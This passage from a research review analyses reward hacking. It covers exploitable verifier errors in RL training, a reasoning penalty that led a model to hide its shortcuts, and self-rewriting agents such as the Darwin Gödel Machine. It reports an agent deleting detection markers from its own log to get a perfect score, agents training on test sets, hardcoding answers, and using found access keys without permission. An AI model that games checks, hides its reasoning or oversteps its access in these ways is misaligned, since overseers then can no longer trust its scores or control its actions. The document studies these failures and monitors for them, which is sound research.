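Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of right answers, all answers that use one particular exploit, and no other wrong answers. At the start, 50% of the model's answers are right, 5% use the exploit and 45% are wrong in other ways. One wrong answer in ten then passes, so FP is 0.1, FN is 0.2 and J is 0.7, as in the earlier example, but the exploit has the highest pass rate of any strategy.

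Rad and colleagues don't analyse this case. In their proofs, they assume that the verifier accepts all wrong strategies at the same rate. But before making that assumption, they derive a more general equation for the probability of each strategy, and the three pass rates can be substituted into it. The outcome below is therefore an inference from their model.

| Stage | Right | Exploit | Other wrong answers | J | Observed pass rate |
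|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.70 | 45% |
| Right answers reach 90% | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0.47 | 75% |
| True accuracy peaks | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.06 | 80% |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.20 | 100% |

For a long time, training looks like a success. The exploit's share of answers shrinks at first, because GRPO favours strategies that are already common. As the other wrong answers disappear, the exploit makes up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, and J falls. The exploit then slowly displaces the right answers. It takes well over ten times as many updates to reach half of all answers as the right answers took to reach 90%. The observed pass rate never falls during this process.

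J measured at the start of training averages over the wrong answers the model gives at that point, so it can't rule out this outcome. The long-run result depends on whether any wrong strategy passes more often than the right ones. If the exploit passed only 70% of the time, training would eventually favor the right answers. This is the bandit result that a persistent exploit does lasting damage only if its observed reward is the highest.

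If the verifier accepted every right answer, the exploit and the right answers would receive the same reward. Learning would then stop as soon as every answer passed, leaving the model with whatever mix of the two it had reached.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced such errors into a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors in 20% or 50% of cases mostly delayed this improvement.

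When a verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect on training depended heavily on the word. With "Certainly", a model learned to open with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64%. With "python", it learned to write code it couldn't run and then state an arbitrary result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. Training with a correct verifier gave 86%.

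To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a correct verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm.

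The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training would work. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. When the researchers made it accept wrong answers on only one side, the range of accepted errors halved, but the results got worse. A likely reason is that accepting errors on only one side trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

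False negatives did much less damage, even when the verifier rejected almost every correct answer. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can avoid a false rejection by changing how it answers, as long as some right answers still pass.

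Real verifiers have exploitable errors too. In tests on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.5. The theory for random errors implies that a model should learn from either verifier. But in one study with a model as judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as only the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

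Some natural verifier errors are harmless because the model doesn't learn to exploit them. In one experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on other problems, and the share of false passes didn't grow over 800 updates.

Occasional use of a correct verifier helps, much as audits do in a bandit problem. Egashira and colleagues found that using one for every tenth update turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using one for every second update. Even then, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. Formulas that correct the updates for known error rates require fewer resources, but they assume random errors, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of them against an exploitable false positive.

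### Rewards that carry no information

Training on random rewards can improve a model, even though a verifier that tosses a coin has J = 0 and its verdicts shouldn't help. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly filled in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On a newer set of problems, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B only slightly.

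Part of the gain may also come from the prompt format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen base model did much worse when prompted in its official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only recovered that loss. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that one experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can shift the starting accuracy considerably.

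Memorisation and formatting may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. GRPO limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and some researchers think this limit favours answers that are already likely. For Qwen, these include answers that use code-style reasoning, which are often right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that this bias is too small to provide a learning signal. It also finds gains in other model families and suggests that stronger models benefit more because more of their randomly rewarded answers are right.

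*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. The number of right answers that happened to get a reward was identical, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

The theory describes only what a model learns from the verifier's verdicts, so accuracy gains from random rewards don't refute it. But they do show that rising accuracy is weak evidence of a good verifier. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the rise is unrelated to the verdicts. The choice of model matters just as much, yet 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

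### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

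Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage of the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, solution features that typically accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. In a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs.

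In bandit terms, the model could take a shortcut openly or silently, and the penalty lowered the observed reward more for the open version. The easiest way to raise that reward was therefore to take the shortcut silently, just as the easiest way for Qwen to pass a verifier that rejected English was to write in Chinese.

The number of shortcuts that the model discussed probably fell by much less than the 61%. If shortcuts became 26% more common and 36.4% of them were silent, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different measures, but it suggests that the wording changed much more than the behaviour did. An audit that searched the reasoning for such terms would have shown a large improvement while the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before.

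## Agents that rewrite their own code against a benchmark

When developers train a model's weights, their own program computes the reward, and the model can influence the reward only through its answers. An agent that rewrites its own code may also change the programs that record its work, and its score can depend on those records.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for a real agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. The language model inside the agent stays the same, and only the code around it changes. Each round has five steps:

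1. Pick a parent from an archive, which at first holds a single simple coding agent. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it is never zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one improvement to itself.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Run the child on 10 benchmark tasks, and on 50 more if it has kept its basic ability to edit code.
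5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In 2025 these scores were comparable to those of the best hand-designed open-source agents, though later models have long since surpassed them.

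Bandit theory predicts a benefit from returning to options that look inferior. The SWE-bench run contains two examples, both ancestors of the best agent that scored below their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system did worse without an archive, but in that comparison it always built on its latest working version, however bad, so the result doesn't show how much an archive helps compared with a search that builds only on its best version.

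### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its own model. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The score was averaged over three tasks and had a maximum of 2.

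One agent scored 1.67 through partial but real repairs, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions. The check could therefore no longer detect any imitation, although the fault remained.

The agents couldn't see the scoring functions. Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more frequent when agents could see the functions, but hiding them didn't prevent this exploit because the agent still produced the log that the functions read. The theory predicts this outcome when a persistent exploit has the highest observed reward. A rule that returns the top-scoring agent would return the one that had disabled the check, even after further rounds.

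### Inherited exploits

The archive resembles BARBAR in that every option always keeps some chance of being selected. But BARBAR collects a new reward each time it pulls an arm, so it can correct an earlier mistake. When the Darwin Gödel Machine picks an agent, it creates a child, which is a new arm, and the parent keeps its old score without being retested. An unlucky low score does limited harm because the agent can still have successful children, but nothing corrects a score that is too high.

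Children also inherit their parent's exploits. Suppose one of ten archived agents appears to solve 80% of its tasks because of an exploit, while the others solve 50%. If an agent's chance of being selected as a parent is proportional to its score, and children score the same as their parents, a rough calculation shows that agents with the exploit will make up about a quarter of the archive when it holds 100 agents, and half when it holds 1,000. The archive does slow the exploit's spread, since a search that always built on the top scorer would put the exploit into every later agent.

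The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, chooses parents by the pooled success rate of all their descendants. Pooling averages out luck, but it doesn't correct for an exploit that all the descendants share, so 20 such descendants provide no more evidence than one.

One advantage of inheritance is that auditing one agent provides information about its relatives. If the audit reveals an exploit, the archive shows which agents descend from the change that introduced it. The developer can remove that branch and continue from another.

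The growing number of agents is less of a problem than in answer refinement, because each agent attempts many tasks. With K = 80 agents and about 60 tasks each, there are about T = 4,800 trials, and √(KT) is about 620. The theorems still don't apply directly, since they assume a fixed set of arms. Regret is also measured only against the best available arm, so it doesn't include the loss from never creating a better agent.

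### Corruption that the learner creates

In the bandit models, an attacker, chance or a faulty test corrupts the rewards. The learner's choices may determine how much corruption it encounters, but they can't create more. This assumption fails when an agent can edit something its score depends on.

Suppose an agent truly passes 60% of its runs and makes one edit that records every failure as a pass. That edit produces about 800 false results over the next 2,000 runs. No outside attacker is needed to produce them, and no corruption budget limits their number.

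The weak corruption measure is then useless, because some possible version of the agent solves nothing and records a pass every time. The largest possible change is therefore 1 in every round, and the measure equals the number of rounds. The strong measure can be zero if the agent never finds such a version. A regret bound of the form d√T + d·C may still hold, but C now depends on the search. A search that is better at finding high scores may also find such a version sooner, which would make C larger and the guarantee weaker.

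The effect on scores also depends on which code the agent changes. If it removes markers from its own log, it corrupts only its own score and those of its descendants. If it could change a scoring program that all agents share, every later version might pass, and the scores would no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones. The no-free-lunch theorem then applies unless the developer has some measurement that the agent can't affect. Chen and colleagues distinguish open-ended self-improvement from bounded refinement by whether the agent can change its own criteria.

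### Evaluators that change under a fixed test

Keeping the evaluator fixed has its own drawback, since agents can adapt to its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. Each entry in their archive contains a task agent, such as a writer of scientific papers, an evaluator, such as a reviewer, and a third agent that can edit all the code in the entry, including its own. Only the program that runs the search and keeps the scores is off limits. The search works as follows:

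1. Freeze one evaluator for a period called an epoch and let it score every task agent's work.
2. Meanwhile, test rival evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with labels from people or from software tests.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the current evaluator only if a rival has a higher score on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, delete every score that depended on the old evaluator and keep the rest.

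Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If an evaluator has judged S anchor cases correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which is lower when there are fewer cases. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 cases scores about 0.73, while a rival that is right on 9 of 10 scores about 0.64 and doesn't replace it. If every score is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, the chosen evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the best candidate.

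The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes scores for the same reason as BARBAR, but it discards only those affected by a change of evaluator. Results from software tests, for example, stay valid when a reviewer changes. In a run without deletion, outdated verdicts piled up and the system stopped replacing evaluators.

A run with a fixed reviewer shows why replacing the reviewer might be necessary. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it judged only 78% of the anchor papers correctly. In runs with replacement, the reviewers judged 91–95% of the anchor papers correctly. Those figures are somewhat inflated because the search had selected the reviewers by their results on the same papers.

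The main experiments compared the system with a search based on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which kept its evaluators fixed.

| Task | Anchor for the evaluator | Outcome measured | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 114 patches, labelled by tests | New tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Programming (Polyglot) | 100 pull requests, accepted or rejected | New tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
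| Writing papers | 100 papers, accepted or rejected | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Writing proofs | 100 proofs, graded by people | Mean mark out of 7 from three model graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The evidence from programming is limited. The difference on the DeepSWE test is two tasks out of 28 (23 solved against 21), and on Polyglot it is three out of 166.

The difference in paper writing is much larger, but the reviewers were models, and one of them came from the same search as the better writer. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are 42% and 26%. These rates are still observed rewards, because no human assessed the papers. For proofs, the evolving system needed about four times as many tokens to reach its best result. Excluding its own grader's scores, its prover averaged 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the search with fixed evaluators and 4.08 for a human-designed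 prover.

### What the anchor checks and what it costs

The anchor consists of audits of the evaluator rather than the agents. This requires few labels, because the same 100 labelled papers can test every rival reviewer, whereas each paper written by the agents would need a new label. A run involved 12,288 evaluations in total.

Reusing the same labels to compare reviewers tends to overstate the accuracy of the one that scores best. With 100 papers, the measured accuracy of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If 20 equally good reviewers had independent errors of this size, the one with the highest score would on average appear about 7 points more accurate than it was.

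A more serious limitation is that none of the labelled papers came from the agents. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was right on 88% of new human-written papers, more than any other reviewer tested, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. An evaluator can therefore do well on the anchor and still overrate the kind of work the search produces.

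Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ and p₋ are the reviewer's accuracy on good and bad anchor papers, and r is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-written papers at about the same rate, roughly 30%. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection. The objective assumes that they all did, so it would also reward a reviewer for rejecting good papers merely because they read like AI-written ones.

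On DeepSWE, software tests provided a check on how well the reviewers judged new work. Youden's index J, also used to measure verifier quality in weight training, is here the share of working patches that a reviewer accepts minus the share of faulty patches that it accepts. J was between about −0.04 and 0.08 for every reviewer except the last, for which it was 0.14. The earlier reviewers accepted nearly everything, even though their scores on the anchor had been rising.

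The best programming agent appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, while one of these lenient reviewers was in place. That agent was probably better because working on two tasks at once improved code that both roles used, and not because of the reviewer's verdicts. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected shared code or both roles.

The system used 37% more tokens than the fixed-evaluator search to reach its best DeepSWE agent, but only a third as many to find a better proof grader. Deleting old scores also creates extra work, but because each epoch is twice as long as the one before, the number of scores to redo is at most twice the number of evaluations. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a biased anchor would let evaluators drift, and that even a good anchor limits them to its own standard.

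Some tasks have no ready-made anchor. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write new benchmarks and rewarded it when models, including its own, scored low on them. The agent could exploit this reward by writing impossible tasks, so each benchmark needed a reference solution that scored at least 0.9, and a model judge checked whether the tasks were feasible, correct and useful. In one run, the version with the lowest scores so far failed the feasibility check. Without the judge, the agent would have built its next version on that one. However, the judge was the same model as the agent, so it may have missed the same faults.

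### Research agents that exploit their scorers

Other agents have cheated besides the one that removed its markers. In *PostTrainBench*, agents have to turn a base language model into a useful assistant. Some trained on the test set, and others downloaded a finished assistant instead of training one. Some generated training data without permission, using access keys they had found. Li and colleagues report that the organisers had to audit their leaderboard again.

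It can be hard to decide what counts as an exploit. The evaluation group METR (2026) studied agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target as quickly as possible. METR estimates that a 1% improvement now costs people roughly $2,500 in labour, so even a small false gain would look valuable. Li and colleagues report that some agents froze part of the model or stopped training as soon as it reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate ones. Such an audit takes an expert's time, whereas in the theory an audit is usually a simple reading of the true reward.

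Making the scorer read-only removes some exploits but not all. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked on Quran recitation data with a metric they could see but not change. One wrote the expected answers into its program in all three of its runs, and the other never did.

Instructions don't reliably stop agents from exploiting the scorer. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 exploited the scorer in all ten runs of a task about speeding up training. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but a further instruction about the situation reduced the number to three in ten. Li and colleagues found that the newer models GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely exploited the scorer when the instructions explicitly forbade it. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* notes that agents sometimes break such rules even while referring to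 them in their reasoning.

A developer could have another model look for exploits in the agent's records. To test this, Li and colleagues assembled HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of research runs. In 41 of them, an agent had exploited its scorer unprompted, and the researchers planted exploits in the other 128. A typical transcript has 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the exploit. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing exploit commands and wrongly flagging others. Since every transcript contains an exploit, the test doesn't show how often a monitor would flag a run without one.

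### Selecting on scores the agent can't see

Self-rewriting doesn't always make exploits more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that shows a research agent public scores while it works. The system selects new versions of the agent by their scores on hidden data. Over eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

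The researchers then tested the agents on a different task, writing faster code for graphics processors, and checked whether speed-ups measured in isolation survived in real training runs. They classed 21 of 38 cases (55%) as reward hacking for the first agent and 12 of 38 (32%) for the last. With so few cases, part of the drop may be chance. Hidden scores plausibly explain the decline, because exploits that work only on the public score don't help an agent get selected, but the experiment had no comparison run that selected on public scores.

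AIDE² also added a patch to stop one hidden scoring script from failing completely whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed this fault instead of exploiting it. But the fault had been lowering the agent's scores, so an agent optimizing only for its score would have made the same repair. The patch also shows that the agent's code could still affect how the system scored it.

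The agent's first version always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final version uses UCB, a bandit algorithm, to choose among five general strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and then improves the best solution found with the chosen strategy. This fits the theory much better than treating every solution as an arm, because the number of arms stays at five and each one collects many scores. The agent also added a penalty for solutions whose scores were far from the median of the top candidates, to guard against lucky results. The penalty didn't change the ranking, so it never affected which solution the agent chose.

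Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² always builds on the version with the highest grade so far. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade can therefore derail the search. Later versions must also beat the inflated grade, so the system may reject real improvements. Grading the leading version again before each comparison would reduce both problems but would not expose an exploit that raises the grade every time.
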